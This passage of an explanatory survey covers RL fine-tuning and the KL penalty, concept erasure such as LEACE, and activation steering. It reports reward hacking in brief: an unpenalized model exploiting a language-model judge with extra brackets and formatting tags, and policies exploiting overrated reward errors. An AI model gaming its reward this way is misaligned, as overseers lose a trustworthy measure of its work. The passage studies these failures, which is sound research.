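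### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce fixed example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested older, unrelated abilities. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics. The reinforcement learning was done without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

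To find out why, they took a small network that had learned about images of handwritten digits and clothing, trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies could get a perfect score. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Networks trained by either method fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it, and changes in activations for 52% to 55%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

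Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. Suppose the network sees an even digit and answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with 0.3 and "7" with 0.2. Rewarding correct answers can change these probabilities to 0.625 for "4" and 0.375 for "8", which moves the policy by a KL divergence of only 0.22. Training on supervised examples that always answer "8" also produces a perfect score, but moves the policy by 1.20. If every correct answer has the same reward, the formula for π* gives the smaller change as β approaches zero. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards settles on the perfect policy closest to the original.

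If distance determines how much a model forgets, the model should forget very little when supervised fine-tuning uses examples from the closest perfect policy. The researchers tested this risky prediction by calculating the closest perfect policy for the digit task. Supervised training on examples from that policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Lai and colleagues independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they attributed this to reinforcement learning also using wrong answers, by training the model to make them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on the science questions. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers still caused little forgetting, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. This favors Shenfeld and colleagues'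 explanation, but the test covered only one task.

The finding supports the KL penalty less directly than it seems to. The best predictor was D(π₀‖π), but the penalty uses D(π‖π₀), which accounted for slightly less in the digit task, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why a large shift on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

### Where the penalty fails

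Gao and colleagues had already found in their work on overoptimization that the penalty offered little benefit over stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

Suppose the original model produces answers that the reward model overrates by at least t with probability 1/t². A new policy produces such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average reward rises by at least about 10, however large t is. If t is 1,000, the policy gives these answers 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. If t is a million, it gives them 0.001% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.00015. As t grows, the penalty shrinks toward zero, and nearly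 all the answers are as good or bad as before. If the probability of such errors were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10, and the penalty would still discourage the new policy.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. The scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for overrated text also found nothing that a policy could usefully exploit. Using the best discovery 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. These reward models therefore don't seem to pose the possible danger described by the earlier theorem. But the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so the light-tailed result may not apply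 either. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards works as well as it does.

Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularization as a replacement for the KL penalty. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where the reward is high but falls quickly after a small change in the policy's parameters. Their method penalizes the squared length of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward flatter regions. They estimate the correction this penalty requires by computing the gradient twice, at slightly different parameter values. In the table of selected results, the instruction row shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the other rows show accuracy.

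| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics, automatic check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at every model size tested on these tasks. With a language model as judge, the KL penalty still did far better than no penalty, since an unpenalized model had learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. With an automatic check, the KL penalty made the small model worse. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the theory behind gradient regularization assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text is discrete. Gradient regularization could also favor a reward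 that is wrong across a wide, flat region.

Developers are just as divided over whether to use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with automatic checks, while the developers of Kimi kept it to stabilize training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the penalized objective as the typical method, and *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for materials science, uses it to keep the model's language and formatting from degrading.

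### Why the mathematics lasted

The formula for π* takes the reward as given, so if the reward is faulty, the best policy is faulty too. A disappointing chatbot is therefore not evidence against the mathematics. For a heavy-tailed reward, no best policy exists, because Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's answers, is infinite however large β is.

The mathematics behind the KL penalty predates its use in language models. Jaques and colleagues took their objective from KL control, a branch of control theory that they trace to work by Emanuel Todorov in 2007 and others, and Rafailov and colleagues also credit the formula to earlier research. The patch brought the formula to language models, which assign an explicit probability to every answer and start from a policy worth preserving. The Bayesian reading and DPO both depend on those two features.

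The formula is also limited because it identifies the best policy without describing how training approaches it. Ackermann and colleagues showed that the route can make a large difference, using a technique called reference resets. The developer periodically replaces π₀ in the penalty with the current policy. After one full round of training, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). A second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, which gives π₀ exp(2r/β), the same as a single round with half the β. In theory, then, resetting should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. But when they trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write summaries, resets raised its win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no single value of β did as well.

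## Removing gender bias from word vectors and the theory of concept erasure

Concept erasure edits representations that a model has already learned, whereas the KL penalty restrains a model during training. The edit prevents a classifier from detecting a chosen attribute, such as gender, in the representations. Concept erasure began as a way to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. The first method mostly hid the stereotypes rather than removing them, but attempts to improve on it led to a theorem that states exactly when a simple classifier can detect an attribute. Researchers now also use erasure to test what information language models rely on.

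### Stereotypes in word vectors

A program learns each word's vector from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News articles. The same arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

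Other researchers were already trying out word vectors in web search and résumé parsing, and Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that these products would absorb and amplify the stereotypes. They imagined someone searching for a computer science student at a university, with two students whose web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. Because the vectors placed computing terms closer to male names, the search engine could rank John's page higher.

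### Projecting out a gender direction

The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. A single direction g accounted for most of the variation in these differences, and they treated it as the gender direction. Their method then has two steps. The first, neutralizing, removes this direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition and rescales the result to length 1:

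w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The second, equalizing, adjusts pairs like "she" and "he" so that they differ only along g, by equal amounts on either side of zero.

A two-dimensional example shows why both steps are necessary. Let g be (1, 0), "nurse" (0.6, 0.8), "she" (0.8, 0.6) and "he" (−0.28, 0.96). The dot product measures similarity, so "nurse" scores 0.96 with "she" and 0.60 with "he". Neutralizing changes "nurse" to (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. It now scores 0.60 with "she" and 0.96 with "he". The bias has reversed because "she" and "he" also differ in their second number. Equalizing gives both words the average second number, 0.78, and first numbers of about 0.63 and −0.63, so "nurse" scores 0.78 with each.

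To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten people. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies from the original vectors and in 6% of those from the edited vectors. The score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0.

### What the projection left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) agreed that the method removed the gender direction, but argued that this direction only indicates the bias and doesn't contain all of it. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

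The edit has little effect on such neighbors because the gender direction makes up a small part of most vectors. Before debiasing, the average size of this component across 327 occupation words was 0.08. If two words with components of 0.08 have a similarity of 0.5, gender contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of it. After neutralizing, their similarity is still about 0.497.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original bias toward each gender and had a program sort their edited vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the unedited vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words, and it correctly identified the original bias of 88.88% of 4,000 others, compared with 98.25% before the edit. A different method, which reduces bias while the vectors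 are learned, had similar problems, with 85.6% on the clustering test and 96.53% on the classification test.

Some of this grouping probably reflects subject matter. The most male-biased words included "rookie" and "training camp", which would be close together in any collection of sports news, so the tests don't measure stereotypes alone. But a résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could still use the same cues to favor men. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described such indirect bias, for example that "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". They offered only a few examples to show that their method reduced it.

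### Removing every direction a classifier can find

Gonen and Goldberg then helped develop a stronger method, iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). The method learns from data which directions to remove. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what remains, repeating until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

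Removing ten directions found this way reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by hand-picked word pairs. After 35 rounds the accuracy was 49.3%, and clusters no longer matched gender. A small neural network could still identify the gender bias of 85.0% of the words.

The method can also remove a lot of unrelated information. For BERT, an early language model, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from representations of short biographies. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) instead removed the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, they found that this single projection protected word vectors about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the other relationships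 between the vectors less.

### When a linear classifier can only guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages matter. Let X be the representation and Z the class, such as male or female. No linear classifier beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

This means that every class must have the same mean representation. A convex loss is one whose graph never bends downward. The usual losses for training linear classifiers are convex.

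If all the classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can do better than giving one constant output. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class's mean, so equal means give every class the same average output. Under a convex loss, replacing the classifier's outputs with that average never increases the average loss. Conversely, if the means differ, adjusting a constant classifier slightly in the direction of the difference lowers the standard training loss.

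The theorem is about loss, so a cutoff can still classify better than chance. For example, if one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a cutoff at zero classifies four of the six values correctly. Ordinary training would not find this cutoff, because a constant guess already minimizes the loss.

The result also helps explain why the 2016 method failed. The difference between "she" and "he" can point in a different direction from the difference between the average female-stereotyped word and the average male-stereotyped word, so removing the first can leave much of the second.

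Many edits make the means equal, including replacing every vector with zero. Of those that multiply each vector by a fixed matrix and add a constant, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four equally common points, each made of two numbers. The first number is unrelated to the label, and the second is the sum of the first and the label.

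| Label | Original point | After setting the second number to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits remove the label completely. Setting the second number to zero moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2, because it also discards what that number shares with the first. LEACE subtracts only the label's contribution, which moves them by an average squared distance of 1.

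The general argument works the same way. LEACE first rewrites the data in coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called whitening, and separates the coordinates that correlate with the attribute from those that don't. Each original number is a weighted sum of these coordinates. To make the means equal, the edit must set the weights on the correlated coordinates to zero. Changing any other weight would only add to the cost, so the best edit leaves the rest alone. The full formula is

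r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

where W whitens the data, P keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For an attribute with two classes, P keeps just one direction.

The theorem applies to any collection of vectors. For example, *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's language or source from its vector, which made it easier to match documents by content. But because the theorem is so general, it can't explain why a network represents gender as it does.

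### Erased information and fair decisions

Giving the classes equal means doesn't stop nonlinear classifiers from telling them apart. If one class takes the values −1 and 1 equally often and the other is always 0, both means are zero, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all such classifiers without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were produced. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) showed that classifiers could still partly recover attributes that several earlier nonlinear methods were meant to erase. The paper's own method protected the attributes better in experiments. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a nonlinear method with guarantees, but these depend on conditions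 on the whole population.

Even perfect linear erasure doesn't make decisions fair. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies. For each profession, they compared the share of women it classified correctly with the share of men. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though a linear classifier could no longer predict gender from them.

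One reason is that LEACE equalizes the means for women and men overall, but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two goals conflict whenever the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose 30% of the women in a dataset and 5% of the men are nurses, and a score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. The average score is then 0.30 for women and 0.05 for men. To equalize these averages, an eraser must either remove the average difference in score between nurses and others or make the score depend on gender within a profession.

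He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models. In every model, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among images with the same task label. Their variant of LEACE equalizes the means within each group of images that share a task label instead, so the representation can still contain whatever information the task label provides about the attribute.

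### Erasure as a test of what a model relies on

If a language model gets worse at predicting words after researchers erase grammatical information, it was probably using that information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this test, called amnesic probing, and used iterative nullspace projection to erase the information. The test needs a control, because removing any large part of a representation can damage a model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared each erasure with the removal of an equal number of random directions. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.12% before any removal.

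| Information removed | Iterative projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 8.74% | 4.67% | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.86% | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Broad parts of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

In the first two rows, iterative projection lowered accuracy less than removing random directions did, so the large drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammar. LEACE lowered accuracy more than its control did in all three rows. Adding the correct grammatical labels back to the erased representations raised accuracy to about 97%, which also suggests that the loss came from the missing grammar.

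Belrose and colleagues had found similar reliance in larger models by erasing information about parts of speech at every layer. The prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalizes the means raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have exaggerated the model's reliance on grammar.

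The test is harder to interpret for some attributes. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE to measure how symptoms affect a model's diagnoses, because a patient can lack a symptom. It doesn't use LEACE for gender or occupation, which have no natural "absent" value to compare with.

Removing directions can also show whether two behaviors depend on the same information. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) studied four language models that answered questionnaires about risk and played gambling games. Adding some directions to a model's activations changed its questionnaire answers, while adding others changed its choices in the games. Each kind of direction kept 92% to 102% of its effect after the researchers removed whatever it shared with the other kind. A model's description of its own attitude to risk may therefore reveal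 little about how it will act.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) returned to the original worry about hiring. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks then found directions for race and gender in four open models and moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. This reduced the differences to below 2.5 points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

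The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using other, artificial examples. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. Karvonen and Marks did not use LEACE, partly because it needs detailed labels that are often unavailable for long texts. Their edit does not guarantee that race is unreadable afterward, and they judged it by its effect on interview decisions.

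## Activation steering and how models represent concepts

Concept erasure removes information from a model's activations, while activation steering adds a vector to them as the model runs. The aim is to make the output more positive, less toxic or more truthful without retraining. Steering has usually controlled models less well than describing the desired behavior in the prompt, but it has been more useful as an experiment. It showed that adding a concept's direction to the activations can change what a model writes, and its failures helped to show where the linear representation hypothesis does not hold.

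### From single sentences to truthfulness

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) wanted to control a language model without training it further. They suspected that the model already contained the information it needed to produce any given sentence. They kept the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, fixed and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make it write one chosen sentence. When they added the vector at a middle layer, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. Adding a vector just before the output step almost never worked.

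They then looked for a vector that would change the sentiment of any sentence. They averaged the vectors for 100 positive reviews and for 100 negative ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". The opposite change was less reliable. At the same strength, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter".

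*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) addressed language models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions even when they seem to have the correct information. In one 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier applied to the activations was 40 percentage points more accurate at recognizing true answers than the model was at giving them. To close this gap, the researchers shifted the activations of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. They chose the heads from which a classifier could best tell true answers from false ones. On a test of 817 questions, this raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment", so the researchers also measured how informative the answers were. Stronger steering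 made answers more truthful but somewhat less helpful.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). The method needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". When the researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result during text generation, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied related methods to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, as part of a broader effort to make AI systems more transparent. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs.

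These methods all began as research rather than as repairs for deployed products. Toxic and false answers were real problems, but the researchers studied them with standard tests on models whose weights anyone could download. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies generally don't give their customers, but developers can steer their own models, as Anthropic did in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

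### How to make a steering vector

The usual procedure starts with examples that differ mainly in the behavior of interest. For refusal, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) paired examples of refusing with examples of complying. The researcher runs the model on each example and records the activation at the last word, where it can contain information from all the earlier text. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector v:

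v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations with the behavior and h⁻ for those without it. The researcher repeats this for every layer, adds each vector at its own layer, and keeps the layer where it works best. While the model writes, the program replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first for cheerfulness and the second for formality. Two cheerful examples have activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), with mean (3, 2). Two gloomy ones have (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with mean (0, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (3, 1). If a new prompt produces the activation (1, 2), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (2.5, 2.5).

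The text becomes more cheerful, but also a little more formal, because one of the cheerful examples happened to be formal. Such accidents tend to cancel out over hundreds of pairs. With α = 5, the activation becomes (16, 7), which is far from every example. The later layers then process an activation unlike any the model normally produces, and the text may turn into nonsense.

One of Turner and colleagues' early experiments used a vector for weddings. Without steering, about 2% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding-related words. Adding the vector at the best layer raised this to more than 90%. The vector also made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings, but hardly affected its predictions of unrelated sentences or its answers to factual questions.

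The results for toxicity were more modest. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of awkward writing rose from 8.9 to 13.8. The newer LLaMA-3's toxicity score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

### An older idea and a new kind of evidence

Steering and the linear representation hypothesis became popular at about the same time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 5 papers that used the exact phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. It attributes the increase to Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition rather than to steering.

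The idea predates the phrase, and Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, trace it to work by Paul Smolensky in 1986. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. Turner and colleagues took their hypothesis from Elhage and colleagues, so steering applied an existing idea.

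The earlier evidence was weaker than the famous analogies suggested, partly because people had picked examples that worked. One popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% in a larger, more varied one.

The other weakness is in linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. Their results depend on how researchers define the concept. When Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces were 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may never use it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it.

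Steering tests whether a direction can affect a model's output. A language model steered toward love writes about love, although nobody trained it to accept such changes. Turner and colleagues point out that most programs would produce garbage if someone added numbers to roughly chosen memory locations. Steering also worked in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

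Adding a direction to a model's activations can show that the direction is enough to produce a behavior, which is better evidence than a probe gives. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without that intervention. Erasing the direction tests whether the model needs it.

### Park and colleagues' formal version

Researchers had been using "linear representation" to mean at least three things. For a concept like gender, it could mean that the differences between the vectors for pairs like "king" and "queen", which differ only in gender, all point in nearly the same direction. It could also mean that a linear probe can read gender from an activation, or that adding a vector can change the gender of the words the model writes. In 2023, Kiho Park and colleagues formalized the idea and showed how the three meanings are related. According to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation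 Addition*, research on steering motivated their work.

Their argument concerns the last step of a language model. The model has computed a vector λ for the text so far, and it has a fixed vector γ for each word it could write next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ), so

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

A probe for gender can use the difference on the right. Adding the same difference to λ can have side effects, so it may not be the best way to steer.

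Suppose the difference between "king" and "queen" is (1, 0), and the difference between "king" and its French translation, "roi", is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, as intended, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The best vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the best vector for changing it.

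Park and colleagues resolved this by measuring angles with what they call a causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates with an invertible matrix A. The change subtracts a constant from the word vectors and then multiplies them by A, and it multiplies the text vectors by the transposed inverse of A. The model's probabilities stay the same. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) turns the gender difference into (1, 0) and the language difference into (0, 1), so the two are at right angles. It also turns the good steering vector, (1, −1), into (1, 0). In the new coordinates, the same vector can be used both to read gender and to change it.

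Park and colleagues found this structure in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model for gender, translation and several other concepts. Later researchers weakened part of the evidence by pointing out that even random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The formal account also applies only to concepts that come in pairs of opposites, and a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious opposite.

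More importantly, the theory covers only the last layer, while steering usually works best in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues list this gap as an open problem. The theory helps explain why reading and steering can require different vectors, but it does not justify adding a vector at an earlier layer, such as layer 15.

### From topics to character

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues extended steering to character traits. An automated process takes a plain-language description of a trait and collects activations with and without the trait. The difference between the two averages is called a persona vector. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, subtracting this vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present without steering the model. Later researchers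 made two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, one for each extreme, and found they could combine traits by adding and subtracting the vectors.

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to identify training data likely to change a model's character. Suppose the answers in a training set average 2.3 along the flattery vector, while the model's own answers to the same questions average 0.8. Because the training answers are 1.5 higher, training on them should push the model toward flattery, and a developer can calculate this difference before training begins.

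Using a direction to forecast the effects of fine-tuning is a harder test of the hypothesis than steering. Steering forces the activations along the direction, so some effect is unsurprising. A forecast succeeds only if the direction also captures how ordinary training changes the model. And because the direction comes from the model before fine-tuning, the results it forecasts were not used to construct it.

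### Steering compared with prompting

Early studies mostly tested steering on a few behaviors and against weak alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods at four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer. One language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. Another gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the user's request and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

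The table also gives each method's score for detecting concepts, which is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or prompting it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| A single direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
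| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Ordinary steering did far worse than prompting, and the gap was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while steering with the difference of means stayed near 0.24. Turner and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion, partly because they compared steering with prompting on OPT, a text predictor that had not learned to follow instructions. Prompting OPT to continue negative film reviews positively made it do so less often than giving it no instruction.

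Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. When they chose and labeled the features more carefully, steering with those features performed almost as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, which had scored 0.615 in the original comparison. Prompting would still score higher.

These scores are stronger evidence against steering as a tool than against the hypothesis. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, so single directions contain information about them. The linear probe detected concepts equally well but was almost useless for steering. A direction can separate two groups of activations without the model's behavior changing smoothly along it.

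### Why a vector works on some inputs and not others

A vector that produces the intended behavior on average may still have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. He found that steering was more reliable when the individual pairs of examples gave similar directions.

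Suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it, where 1 means exactly the same direction. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.32, so the average no longer describes either pair well.

Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. He also made vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which makes it hard to claim that any one of them is the direction the model uses to represent that behavior.

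Part of the problem is that the same steering strength α can be too weak for one input and strong enough to ruin the text for another. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) chose the strength separately at each word, moving the activation as far as possible while keeping it within the range normally seen when the behavior is present. Averaged over seven datasets, this method controlled behavior better than a fixed strength in all six models they tested. They also changed how the examples and layers are chosen, so adjusting the strength may not account for the whole improvement.

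*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation to overlap between concepts. The paper still assumes that each concept has a direction but, as in superposition, allows the directions of independent concepts to overlap.

For a particular input, the ideal change leads straight from the current activation to one that expresses the concept in fluent text. This line is the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector made from other examples will usually point slightly to one side, which can strengthen either the intended concept or competing ones, depending on the side. Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of this deviation but not its effect, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference between activations. They report evidence for this structure across 100 concepts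 and several models.

The cylindrical account is compatible with Braun's success in predicting reliability. He predicted which behaviors would be easier to steer overall, while the cylindrical account implies that the result for a single input can remain unpredictable even for a behavior that usually responds well.

### When the path is curved

Wurgaft and colleagues question whether steering should move activations in a straight line. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven possible answers lay in order around a loop. They then moved the activation gradually from one day to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the loop.

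To see why the path matters, suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are then about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the center, where no day lies. In the experiment, following the straight path made probability jump between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes made an unrelated word more likely than any day. Following the curve moved the most likely answer from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn.

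The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.93 along straight paths and 0.34 along curved ones. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), curved paths did better by an average factor of 2.8.

The researchers then ran the test in reverse, starting with a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to follow the curve. The activations they found still followed the curve much more closely than a straight line did. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's behavior and is not just a pattern in its activations. However, all the concepts tested have a known order, and the model's next word states the answer directly. The researchers did not test refusal or flattery, for which nobody knows what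 the right curve would look like.

### What survives of the hypothesis

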